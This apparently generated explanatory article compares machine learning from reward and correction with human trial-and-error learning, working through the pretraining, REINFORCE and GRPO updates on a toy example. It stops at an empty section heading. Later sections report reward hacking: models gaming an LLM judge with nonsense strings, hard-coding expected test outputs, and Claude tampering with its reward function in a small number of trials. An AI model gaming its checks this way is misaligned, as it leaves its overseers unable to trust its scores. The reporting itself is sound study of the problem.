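# Machine training and human trial-and-error learning: is "guessing and being corrected" a fair comparison?

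## The comparison and the kinds of feedback it covers

People who explain artificial intelligence to a general audience often say that a machine learns the way a child or a student does, by guessing, finding out that the guess was wrong, and guessing better next time. The comparison comes up most often with large language models, which generate text one small piece at a time and are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about whether it is fair. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the comparison to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in an interview titled *Richard Sutton*. Sutton had received the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a score given to its own actions.

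Patel argued that early in its training, a language model guesses the next piece of text, and the guess differs from the actual text. He called this "in some sense" a very short form of RL and compared it to a child trying to say a word and getting it wrong. Sutton rejected the comparison. He replied that a language model learns from training data, which "will never be available during its normal life", because ordinary experience doesn't include labels for the right action. When Patel asked whether school counted as training data, Sutton conceded that he should not have said "never", wondered aloud whether he might say it even of school, and then dismissed formal schooling as an exception that no theory should be based on.

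A few minutes earlier, Patel and Sutton had disagreed about what the model is guessing. For Patel, guessing the next piece of text and adjusting to the surprise is prediction in the ordinary sense. Sutton answered that the next piece of text is what the model should say, not what the world will do after the model says it. So when the model's word differs from the one in the text, Patel would call it a failed prediction, while Sutton would call it an imperfect copy of someone else's action.

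### Training a language model

Patel's "guess" is the output of a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. It has to turn a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, which amounts to 30,000 numbers (three per pixel), into a single number, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. People label a set of photographs, and a formula called the cost or loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Training changes the parameters until that error is small. Hanada sees no conceptual difference between this and fitting a line through points on a graph. The usual method is gradient descent, in which a computer changes every parameter slightly in the direction that most reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers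 keep some photographs aside for testing, because a network could score perfectly on the training photographs by memorising them.

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "the cup fell off the", a model might give "table" 40 per cent, "shelf" 20 per cent and "moon" almost nothing. If the text continues with "shelf", a lower probability for "shelf" means a larger measured error. The guess is therefore the full set of probabilities, and the model does not have to output a word.

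Hanada uses a coin to explain what it means to make such an error small. Suppose a coin lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. If the probability of heads were 0.5, this result would occur about 0.1 per cent of the time. If it were 0.85, the result would occur about 24 per cent of the time. The method of maximum likelihood picks 0.85 because no other value makes the result more probable. Training on text applies the same principle to billions of parameters instead of one, and favours the settings that make the text people actually wrote most probable, without checking whether its sentences are true.

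Developers usually train a language model in several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in existing text. Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, estimates that the volume of this training is equivalent to tens of thousands of years of human experience. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not reliably answer a question. The developers then train the model to imitate good answers to example questions by predicting those answers token by token, with the same kind of error measure as in pretraining.

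Two forms of RL commonly follow. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and that network's output serves as the score. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. In *From teaching machines to teaching people* (Scallan, 2026), the RL researcher Michael Littman describes a version for mathematics in which an AI system produces a proof, the proof is checked, and the result goes back into training.

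The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to RLVR in 2025 with two models, R1-Zero and R1. Only R1 had some additional training under human supervision, but the two scored similarly on a mathematics benchmark, with 79.8 per cent for R1 and 77.9 for R1-Zero, according to Nature Asia. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* described the method as "pure reinforcement learning", which applies to the training after pretraining. Even R1-Zero began as a base model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Patel doubts that such results would have been possible without that start, since a model has to get some answers right before a reward can teach it anything.

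### Being told the answer and being told the score

Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish two kinds of feedback. Instructive feedback gives the right response, regardless of what the learner did. Evaluative feedback measures only how good the learner's response was, so it depends entirely on that response.

Barto and Dietterich (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate evaluative feedback with a person looking for a phone signal in an unfamiliar place. The caller walks about, watching the signal indicator or asking "Do you hear me now?" From each reading, the caller learns how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or even which way to walk next. With instructive feedback, somebody who knows the area tells the caller where reception is best.

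Only the wandering caller has to explore. Barto and Dietterich explain that someone looking up a name in a telephone directory can recognise the right entry on sight and stop, but a spot is the best for a call only in comparison with others. The caller therefore has to try worse spots to find out that they are worse. Next time, the caller can remember the spot that worked and go straight back to it.

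Pretraining is instructive by these definitions, because the text supplies the actual next token whatever probabilities the model gave. Imitation of example answers works the same way. RLHF and RLVR are evaluative, because the model produces its own answer and receives a score for it. They also raise the credit assignment problem of working out which of many steps deserves credit or blame for an outcome. Littman encountered this problem as a student in the 1980s, when he wrote a program to play noughts and crosses and wondered how a result at the end of the game could show what to do at the beginning. For a language model, the equivalent of a game may be an answer tens of thousands of tokens long, with one score at the end.

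In his follow-up essay, Patel argued that the two kinds of learning are continuous, describing imitation as RL in which the episode lasts a single token and the reward grows with the accuracy of the prediction. Two decades earlier, Barto and Dietterich had accepted that an instructive task can be turned into an evaluative one by treating a small error as a large reward, but they saw no reason to do this because it makes the task harder. The conversion discards the correct answer and keeps only a score. It generally can't be reversed, because a score for one response does not contain the correct response.

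People have long confused trial-and-error learning with learning from labelled examples. Frank Rosenblatt and Bernard Widrow, who built some of the first artificial neural networks around 1960, used the language of reward and punishment to describe machines that learned from labelled examples. Some later textbooks used "trial and error" for any network that adjusts itself after a mistake. Both Patel's usage and Sutton's irritation come out of this history.

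### Trial and error in psychology

Research on the human side of the comparison began with experiments on cats. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever, and timed their escapes. A cat that first took 300 seconds of clawing and scrambling to get out might take six or seven after many trials. Thorndike (1911) generalised this finding in *Animal Intelligence* as the law of effect. When an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur, while those followed by discomfort become less likely to recur. He defined satisfaction as any state of affairs that the animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to keep.

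He insisted on the word "closely". If turning a button opened one box after a second, and others after five, fifty and five hundred seconds, a cat would learn the first fastest and, he thought, would almost certainly never learn the last. This is credit assignment again, because the cat has done many other things by the time the door opens.

Thorndike meant the law to cover people, and he applied it to how children learn to speak, the case Patel would choose. In his account, a child babbles many sounds, companions accept some of them as words and reward them, and the child comes to use those sounds to get results. This feedback is evaluative. But Thorndike also allowed that hearing a word from someone else can show a speaker whether his own pronunciation is right, which is closer to instruction.

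Thorndike's later experiments used people. Subjects chose among several possible responses to an item, and the experimenter announced "Right" or "Wrong". *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Postman, 1947) recounts that Thorndike found that "Right" strengthened a response while "Wrong" failed to weaken it, and that he revised the law to remove the direct effect of punishment. Critics objected that, with five possible responses, he had assumed a person unaffected by feedback would repeat a given response 20 per cent of the time, although people favour some responses over others. Experimenters who measured the real rate of repetition found that "Wrong" weakened responses about as much as "Right" strengthened them, though Thorndike's group disputed this too.

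Another objection in Postman's review, from the psychologist Edward Tolman and his co-workers, matters more for the comparison with machines. They argued that people can treat such announcements as information, so the announcements need not act as rewards or punishments. A subject who hears "wrong" may simply learn to try something else, and how much the subject learns depends on the number of alternatives. "Wrong" rules out only one of five options, but when there are two it identifies the correct answer, which makes evaluative feedback as good as instruction for anyone able to draw the inference.

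A different tradition studied expectation. In Pavlovian conditioning an animal hears a tone, say, and then receives a puff of air to the eye, and the puff comes whatever the animal does. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how the tone comes to predict the puff. In slightly simplified notation from Navarro, in *RW1972*, it reads:

ΔV = αβ(λ − e)

V is the strength of the association between the tone and the puff, and ΔV is its change on one trial. The expectation e is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present, λ is the maximum strength the puff can support, and α and β set the speed of learning. The term in brackets is a prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected. When the outcome is a reward, researchers call this gap a reward prediction error.

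If λ is 1, αβ is 0.2, and earlier trials have brought the tone's strength to 0.40, the next pairing adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.12, raising it to 0.52. The pairing after that adds only 0.096, because the puff is now less surprising. The rule also explains blocking. If the tone's strength has reached 1 when the experimenter starts switching on a light along with it, the animal already fully expects the puff. The error is therefore zero, and the light gains no strength however often it comes before the puff. In experiments, animals do learn little or nothing about the added signal.

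The rule has also been applied outside the animal laboratory. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, list applications to verbal learning, to how people sort things into categories and to human judgments of correlation. In engineering, Widrow and Marcian Hoff had already published essentially the same formula in 1960 to train artificial networks. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* treats simple models of conditioning as applications of gradient-based optimization, the family of methods that includes gradient descent.

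In psychology, learning from error can therefore mean learning which actions to take from their consequences, as Thorndike described, or correcting a prediction about something the learner does not control, as Rescorla and Wagner described. Pretraining looks more like the second, because the next token in the text is fixed in advance, although Patel used the vocabulary of the first.

### Three claims in one phrase

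People who say that a machine learns by guessing and being corrected may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

The comparison can be a claim about mechanism, that what changes inside the machine after an error, and the way it changes, resembles what changes inside a person. Sutton makes a claim of this kind about his own field, reinforcement learning (RL), in a set of tutorial slides titled *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, where he calls it "the kind of machine learning most like natural learning". Barto and Dietterich were more guarded, calling the connection between RL and the details of animal learning "far from straightforward" because people who build artificial learners care more about what computers can do than about copying animals. Patel defends the likeness but concedes that no method of machine learning fully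 describes how people learn. He suggests that supervised learning, the instructive kind, may be to human cultural learning what planes are to birds.

Comparing machines and people to planes and birds drops the claim that they learn by similar mechanisms but keeps the claim about content, that they end up having learned the same things. Patel holds that language models have developed a deep representation of the world because their training rewards it, and he cites the range of subjects they can teach him. Sutton holds that they have learned to predict what a person would say, which he distinguishes from predicting what will happen. Nobody can settle that dispute by inspecting the training method alone. Two pupils may get identical scores on the seven times table, one by recitation and the other by repeated addition, and a teacher who wants to know whether they learned the same thing has to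 give them a problem outside the table, such as 7 × 23.

The remaining claim is that the machine understands. The comparison is a premise in the argument for this claim: people come to understand things by trying and being corrected, machines are also corrected, and so machines understand too. The argument also needs a reason to think that this way of learning produces understanding.

Popular accounts seldom say which claim they intend. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* said that R1-Zero and R1 learned by trial and error, without explicit directions to the solution, "much like a human completing a puzzle". Lehman (2025), introducing a research paper on RL, used the comparison of learning to play a video game. Both comparisons concern the kind of feedback and leave out understanding. The puzzle comparison is loose, at least if the puzzle is a jigsaw, because someone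 doing a jigsaw can see whether each piece fits, while DeepSeek's models were rewarded when a finished answer was correct. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's researchers cut back their anthropomorphic descriptions in response to reviewers' comments when they published their work in *Nature*.

Runestone Academy's *Mythbusting*, a section of an online textbook, lists "AI learns like humans" as a misconception. It acknowledges some superficial similarities in the process, but says that AI systems make statistical associations from the data people give them and lack the embodied experience and social interaction from which humans learn. It concludes that AI "cannot develop true understanding or common sense". That conclusion relies on the same unstated assumption as the optimistic argument, that how a system learned determines whether it understands.

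## What the training equations do with a guess

A toy model with only four possible next tokens can show how training responds to a wrong guess. Suppose that after "the cup fell off the" the model gives "table" a probability of 0.5, "shelf" 0.3, "counter" 0.15 and "moon" 0.05, and the right token is "shelf".

### The pretraining update

The network first computes a score for each token, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

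p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

In this formula, z_k is the score of token k, p_k is its probability, and the sum runs over all four tokens. Since the probabilities add up to 1, raising one token's score lowers the probabilities of the others.

Pretraining measures the error as −ln p, where p is the probability of the right token. With "shelf" at 0.3 the error is 1.20, and at 0.9 it would be 0.11. In terms of the scores, the error is

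L = ln Σ_j e^(z_j) − z_right

The gradient consists of the rates at which L changes as each score rises. Raising the score of any token k increases the first term at a rate of p_k. Raising the score of the right token also increases z_right, at a rate of 1, and that reduces the error. So the gradient for each score is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the right token and 0 for every other:

(0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) − (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0.5, −0.7, 0.15, 0.05)

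Gradient descent moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient. The score for "shelf" goes up, and each of the other scores goes down by an amount proportional to that word's probability. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of "shelf" rises from 0.300 to 0.323 and that of "table" falls from 0.500 to 0.478.

In a real network, training can't adjust each score separately and must instead change the parameters that produce the scores. The backpropagation algorithm works back through the network's layers to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the scores, and the computer then changes all the parameters accordingly. RL on language models uses the same algorithm but starts from different changes to the scores.

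The computer never picked "table" and tried it. The calculation used all four probabilities and the right answer, and would have worked the same way if "shelf" had already been the most probable word. Pretraining therefore involves correction without trying out a guess. It is closer to reading a sentence while half expecting a different word than to saying a word aloud and hearing that it was wrong. For the right token, the arithmetic also matches the bracketed term in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with an outcome of 1 and an expectation of 0.3.

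### The reinforcement learning update

In REINFORCE, one of the basic RL methods, the computer picks one token at random according to the probabilities, and that token earns a reward r. The computer subtracts a baseline b, usually an estimate of the average reward. Researchers call the difference the advantage, and it sets the size and direction of the update:

change in scores = (r − b) × (s − p)

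Here s is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest, so an update in the direction s − p makes the sampled token more probable. A negative advantage, r − b, reverses the direction and makes the token less probable. When the baseline b equals the expected reward, r − b is a reward prediction error, which neuroscientists have also looked for in the brain.

Suppose the computer samples "table", which earns 0, and the baseline is 0.3. Then the scores change by

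−0.3 × (0.5, −0.3, −0.15, −0.05) = (−0.15, +0.09, +0.045, +0.015)

The score of "table" goes down and all the others go up, including "moon". "Shelf" rises most, but only because the model already ranked it second. If "moon" had been the right answer, the update would have been the same. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves in general that when training penalizes a token, the alternatives gain in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the most probable one gains most.

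That may be a sensible response to a failure, provided the model's existing ranking is good. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same pattern, apart from an extra factor for the probability of the guess. It compares this pattern with entropy regularisation, a technique for keeping a model's output varied. Entropy regularisation raises the scores of improbable tokens simply because they are improbable, so here it would favour "moon".

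Tolman's point about people who hear "Wrong" applies here too. A person who knows that exactly one of the four tokens is correct can rule out "table", and if that person started with the same probabilities as the model, the probability of "shelf" would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. The REINFORCE update, with the same step size of 0.1 as before, raises it only from 0.300 to 0.304. Engineers keep the steps small partly because the same parameters must also work for every other sentence.

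### Where the two updates agree

The table gives the REINFORCE update for each token the computer might have sampled, with a reward of 1 for "shelf", 0 for anything else, and the same baseline of 0.3.

| Token sampled | Probability | Change to "table" | Change to "shelf" | Change to "counter" | Change to "moon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | 0.5 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.045 | +0.015 |
| "shelf" | 0.3 | −0.35 | +0.49 | −0.105 | −0.035 |
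| "counter" | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.255 | +0.015 |
| "moon" | 0.05 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.045 | −0.285 |
| Weighted average | | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.045 | −0.015 |
| Pretraining | | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

A single update can be badly wrong. Sampling "counter" or "moon", for example, raises the score of "table", which is also wrong. But the average update is exactly 0.3 times the pretraining update, where 0.3 is the probability the model already gave to the right answer. The same relation holds whenever there is one right answer. The baseline cancels out of the average, and wrong tokens contribute nothing because their reward is zero. This leaves the update for the right token multiplied by the probability of sampling it.

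The relationship holds for whole answers that a program marks right or wrong, as well as for single tokens. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the gradient that raises the logarithm of the success rate is the ordinary RL gradient divided by the success rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this difference by counting attempts. Ordinary RL raises the chance of succeeding in one attempt, while maximum likelihood, the principle behind pretraining, also gives weight to the chance of at least one success in two attempts, in three, and in every larger number. In the toy example, where the success rate is 0.3, these terms contribute 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on times the RL update, which adds up to 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

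Patel's claim that imitation is a form of RL with one-token episodes therefore has an exact version, but with a different reward. *Diversity or Precision* (2025) rewrites the pretraining update as RL in which a sampled token gets a reward of 1/p if it matches the text and 0 if it does not, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. "Shelf" would get 3.3, and "moon" would have got 20 if it had been right. The reward is larger when the model assigned the correct token a lower probability, whereas Patel described a reward that grows with the accuracy of the prediction.

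The equivalence holds only on average, and the average can be misleading when the right answer is rare. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, the average RL update is a millionth of the pretraining update, and the computer will need about a million samples to find the answer once. Pretraining makes its strongest correction in this case. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, ran into this problem on a project to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that an agent that starts by pressing keys at random gets rewards too rarely to learn from them. Developers now start such agents from a pretrained language model.

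### Learning from a group of attempts

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics question and a program marks two of them right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

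right answers: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73

wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58

Each token's update then has a weight of +1.73 if the answer was right and −0.58 if it was wrong. If only one of the eight answers had been right, the weight for its tokens would have been +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight, which recovers part of the factor that separates RL from pretraining.

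If all eight answers are wrong, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. It also learns nothing if all eight are right. At a success rate of 1 in 100, about 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no success. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of groups were entirely wrong at the start of training on a set of olympiad-level problems. Its formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but the advantages in these groups are still 0. Researchers dispute whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, partly because the model learns nothing from groups with no correct answer.

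A person who fails eight times at a puzzle may learn eight things that do not work. GRPO learns nothing from eight attempts that all fail, because it learns only from differences in reward between attempts. REINFORCE with a fixed baseline lowers the probability of a failed answer, as it did with "table", but a model can fail at a long problem in so many ways that ruling them out one at a time helps very little.

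### How much a score can convey

Information theory gives a way to compare the two kinds of feedback. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, the average information in a pass or fail mark, in bits, is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

A right-or-wrong mark carries the most information, 1 bit on average, when the success rate is one half. At a success rate of 1 in 100, it carries about 0.08 bits on average. Almost all of the marks are then expected failures, which carry about 0.01 bits each, while the rare success carries about 6.6 bits.

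If the model gave "shelf" a probability of 0.3, learning that it was the right token conveys 1.7 bits of information. Pretraining provides such information for every token of the text, though many tokens are easier to predict and convey less. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, says that an RL episode conveys the same amount of information however long the answer is, while the information from feedback on every token grows with the number of tokens.

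Bits measure how surprising something is, not how much it is worth learning. A stranger's surname in a news story may carry more bits than the key step in a proof. So the gap between 0.08 bits and hundreds shows how little a model can learn from a rare pass or fail mark, but it does not show that the model learns proportionally more of what matters from pretraining.

### One mark for a long answer

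A single mark is harder to use when the answer is long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, reports that answers run from about 500 tokens for school mathematics to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents that use tools over many turns routinely produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens per task. GRPO and the basic form of REINFORCE give all those tokens the same advantage. If an agent makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and then does dozens of things correctly, the correct actions get the same penalty as the mistake.

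Karpathy complained to Patel that RL is "terrible" for this reason. His example was a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right. Training then makes every token in those three more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". He said a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and after finding a solution would go back over it to see which parts had gone well. He thought language models had no equivalent of this review. He also thought imitation, which came before RL, was worse, because RL can at least discover solutions that nobody has written down.

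The GRPO example shows why the method works despite this. Suppose some of the eight answers contain a pointless detour. If it appears in one of the two right answers and three of the six wrong ones, its weights add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or roughly zero, which is correct for a step that makes no difference. But if it appears in one right answer and only one wrong one, the total is +1.15 and training makes the detour more common. Over enough attempts, such accidents average out. Karpathy called the problem noise. Noise increases the computing time needed but doesn't make learning impossible. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that works for shorter answers.

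An obvious remedy is to mark each step. Karpathy explained that nobody has a simple automatic way to mark a half-finished solution, so laboratories use another language model as the judge, and training then produces answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses. In one case he recalled, the scores suddenly became perfect. The answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was not in the judge's training data and that the judge happened to rate as completely correct. Developers can add that string to the training data, but the retrained judge will have other weaknesses.

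### Reviewing, correcting and teaching

Karpathy said that papers on reflection and review were starting to appear. By the end of 2026 there were several, and some describe methods close to what he said people do.

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its design on a theory of how people learn from experience. The model attempts a task and receives feedback in words as well as a score. If the attempt went badly, the model writes a reflection on how to improve, then tries again with the reflection in its prompt. RL updates the model on both attempts and the reflection. Finally, the model trains on its successful second attempts with only the original question in the prompt, so that it can produce them without the reflection.

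They tested this on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, without telling the models the rules. Qwen3-4B scored 0.06 with ordinary RL and 0.87 with the new method, using about the same amount of computing per task. For Olmo-3-7B, the scores were only 0.04 and 0.20. On HotpotQA, where a model searches for facts and combines them, the gains were at most 11 percentage points. The large Sokoban gain fits the arithmetic of all-wrong groups, since ordinary RL had few successes to learn from. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reflection, because the reflecting model also reads verbal feedback that ordinary RL reduces to a number.

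In the wrong answers that Yang and colleagues examined, more than 60 per cent of first errors came after the fiftieth step, so penalizing every step equally also penalizes a long stretch of correct work. They gave a model its own failed solution and a correct reference solution, and asked it to find the first wrong step and write a replacement for that step alone. On 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, continuing from the wrong step succeeded 0.07 per cent of the time and solved 29 problems at least once. Continuing from the replacement succeeded 1.56 per cent of the time and solved 80. Without the reference solution, the success rate was 0.17 per cent, so most of the benefit came from having a worked answer to compare against.

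They then trained the model on its own correct opening steps followed by the replacement step, and ran RL afterwards. The average score rose from 21.2 for the original model to 28.3 with RL alone and 33.7 with the corrections and RL. Those averages include the training problems as one of five entries. On the four test sets alone, the averages are about 25.1, 32.0 and 34.9, so the corrections add about three points to what RL achieves. Training on the complete reference solutions before RL gave a five-entry average of 20.8, slightly below the original model's 21.2. The reference solutions may have worked less well than the corrections because they were so unlike anything the model would have written.

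*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses comments written after the event to assign credit to individual actions. One language model takes a record of what happened and generates a comment on each action. The method then measures how much the comment changes the acting model's probabilities, and credits actions that become more likely. In a toy world with a key at one end of a corridor and a door at the other, the method estimated the value of each action with about a hundredth of the samples that simple averaging needed.

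In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher, usually a stronger model, computes the probability it would have given each token. The penalty for a token is ln p_student − ln p_teacher, so it is largest where the student gave the token a high probability and the teacher gave it a low one. Thinking Machines compares ordinary RL to playing chess and hearing only who won, imitation to watching a grandmaster reach positions that a beginner never reaches, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of your own moves. In one of its examples, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks that they melt. The largest penalties fall on the words that begin the wrong lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets no penalty because it was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

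The developers of the Qwen models reported, in figures that Thinking Machines reproduces, that a model reached 67.6 per cent on a competition mathematics test with RL, which took 17,920 hours of processor time, and 74.4 per cent with on-policy distillation, which took 1,800. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with RL and then used it to teach the original version, which caught up in seven to ten times fewer updates. But that saving leaves out the computation RL had already used to find the strategies that the teacher passed on. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends sparse rewards for models that can explore, and a teacher's token-by-token guidance for passing on what they find. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that a student still needs to produce usable attempts before a teacher can grade them.

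In on-policy distillation, whether the teacher supplies the right answer or only a grade depends on the version. In the toy model, the teacher might give the four tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.08 and 0.02. In the most common version, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the teacher grades only the token that the student sampled. If that was "table", the penalty is ln 0.5 − ln 0.1 = 1.61, and the student's scores change by (−0.80, +0.48, +0.24, +0.08). This is the same REINFORCE update as before, but stronger, and it still raises "moon". *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) accordingly treats this version as RL with a reward from the teacher. A fuller version compares the probabilities of all the tokens. The scores then change by about (−0.48, +0.49, 0.00, −0.01), which singles out "shelf" as the token to raise.

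More feedback is not always better, either. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a small student reached 30.2 per cent accuracy when trained on the teacher's scores for every token, but 38.4 per cent when trained on a random 80 per cent of them. A larger student did nearly as well with a random tenth of the tokens (70.6 per cent) as with all of them (71.2 per cent). Much of the teacher's token-by-token feedback is evidently redundant or even harmful, which is another reason not to equate bits of feedback with learning.

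These results are evidence against Karpathy's claim that nothing in language models resembles a review, at least for the small models in these experiments. They also support his diagnosis, since the gains come from replacing the single final mark with more specific feedback. But that feedback has to come from a reference solution, a stronger model, or an environment that returns a written description of what went wrong.

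### What the reward does

The reward in the REINFORCE equation is a number that multiplies an update, whereas in ordinary speech a reward is something the learner gets and enjoys. When "table" got a reward of 0, the computer turned that into a factor of −0.3 and changed the parameters. The network never received either number as an input, and it did not have to represent them for the update to work.

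The AI safety researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) built an argument on this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, crediting conversations with Quintin Pope for the insight. The essay argues against many people's expectation that a sufficiently capable RL system would want reward and seize control of whatever supplied it. Turner proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", to describe what the number does. If someone presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever computations led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. They strengthen a desire for button presses only if thoughts about the button were already helping to produce the behaviour. Turner says a system optimises reward only if it would reliably choose to get the reward with the task left undone rather than complete the task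 and get no reward.

Turner limits the argument to methods like REINFORCE that adjust behaviour directly. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses each action by calculating future reward, aims at reward by construction. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The two positions are compatible as far as the equation goes, because a system that plans by predicting its own reward has to represent reward, and the toy model does not.

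Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments, that a system early in RL would know nothing about reward and so would have no thoughts about it to strengthen. Language models have already read about reward before RL begins, and in a later essay, published as TurnTrout, he accepts that training could strengthen such thoughts. The equation shows only that a model can learn from reward without wanting it, but Turner still predicts that training will not usually produce a system that pursues reward above all. His main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards tampering with its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Models do often exploit badly written tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs, but Turner classes this as finding an unintended way to pass the test, not as valuing reward for its own sake.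 He concedes that the two motives can produce the same behaviour and that nobody has a reliable test to separate them.

REINFORCE strengthens whatever response came before a good outcome, much as in Thorndike's law of effect, but its equation contains nothing like the satisfaction in Thorndike's law or like hearing the word "wrong". Experiential Reinforcement Learning does have something like hearing "wrong", because the feedback goes into the prompt and the model can use it in its next attempt before any parameter changes.

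### Whether it is all supervised learning

In *The New Associationism* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild draws a broader conclusion from the mathematics, arguing that supervised learning is at the core of nearly all modern AI. He calls it learning from "evaluative feedback", but he means what reinforcement learning researchers call instructive feedback.

Language models are his easiest case, with the next token as the target. In the less obvious case of image generators, engineers add random noise to a picture and train a network to predict that noise, which they know because they added it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it bit by bit until a new picture remains. For RL, his example is a chess program that learns to predict how promising a position is. The target for each prediction is the eventual result, or the program's own estimate a few moves later.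 Good predictions can then guide the choice of moves. He accepts that almost any problem can be redescribed as supervised learning, and says the interesting discovery is how many of these redescriptions work in practice.

Rothschild uses this to defend associationism, the old view that minds learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. He concludes that if AI systems are useful models of human learning, they support the view that a single gradual, error-driven mechanism works across many subjects. He grants that AI systems learn from far more data than any person does, that their algorithms have no known biological implementation, and that their success also depends on the design of the networks. He accepts Sutton's point that nature does not provide labelled examples, but suggests that brains may construct their own targets, for instance by predicting the next moment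 of experience and comparing the prediction with what happens.

The toy example supports him on pretraining, where "shelf" is plainly a target. In the RL version, his account fits the baseline. If a second network had predicted an average reward of 0.3 and the token then earned 0, that 0 would be the target for the network's next prediction. But the update to the four tokens, (−0.15, +0.09, +0.045, +0.015), contains no target. It would have been the same whichever of the other three tokens was right. GRPO weakens his case further because it gets its baseline by averaging the rewards from a group of attempts, so it doesn't need a network to predict the reward.

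A defender of Rothschild could reply that RL trains the model to imitate its own answers, with a weight attached. This is correct for successes. When the computer samples "shelf", the update is 0.7 times the pretraining update, and Yang and colleagues point out that the two methods have the same form when the data contain only correct solutions. For failures the weight is negative, so the update makes the sampled answer less likely without specifying what should replace it. Calling that supervised learning is the kind of redescription that Rothschild himself considers uninformative.

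His argument holds up better for the newer methods, which he does not discuss. Yang and colleagues turn a failed solution into a text with a corrected step, then train on it exactly as in pretraining, with a right token at every position. Shi and colleagues do the same with successful second attempts. Much of the work in both methods is constructing a target when the task supplied only a mark, which is the pattern Rothschild describes. In Shi and colleagues' method, however, the model wrote the target itself, and the target exists only because the model's attempt succeeded.

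## Laboratory experiments on people learning from reward and error

Psychologists usually model how people learn from reward with a version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule in which the prediction is the value of an action. After each outcome, that value moves a fraction of the way towards the reward, and this fraction is called the learning rate. Recent experiments suggest that people often don't learn this way, even in the simple tasks that psychologists use to study the rule. If they did, "guessing and being corrected" would describe them about as well as it describes a machine trained with REINFORCE.

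### Matching pictures to keys

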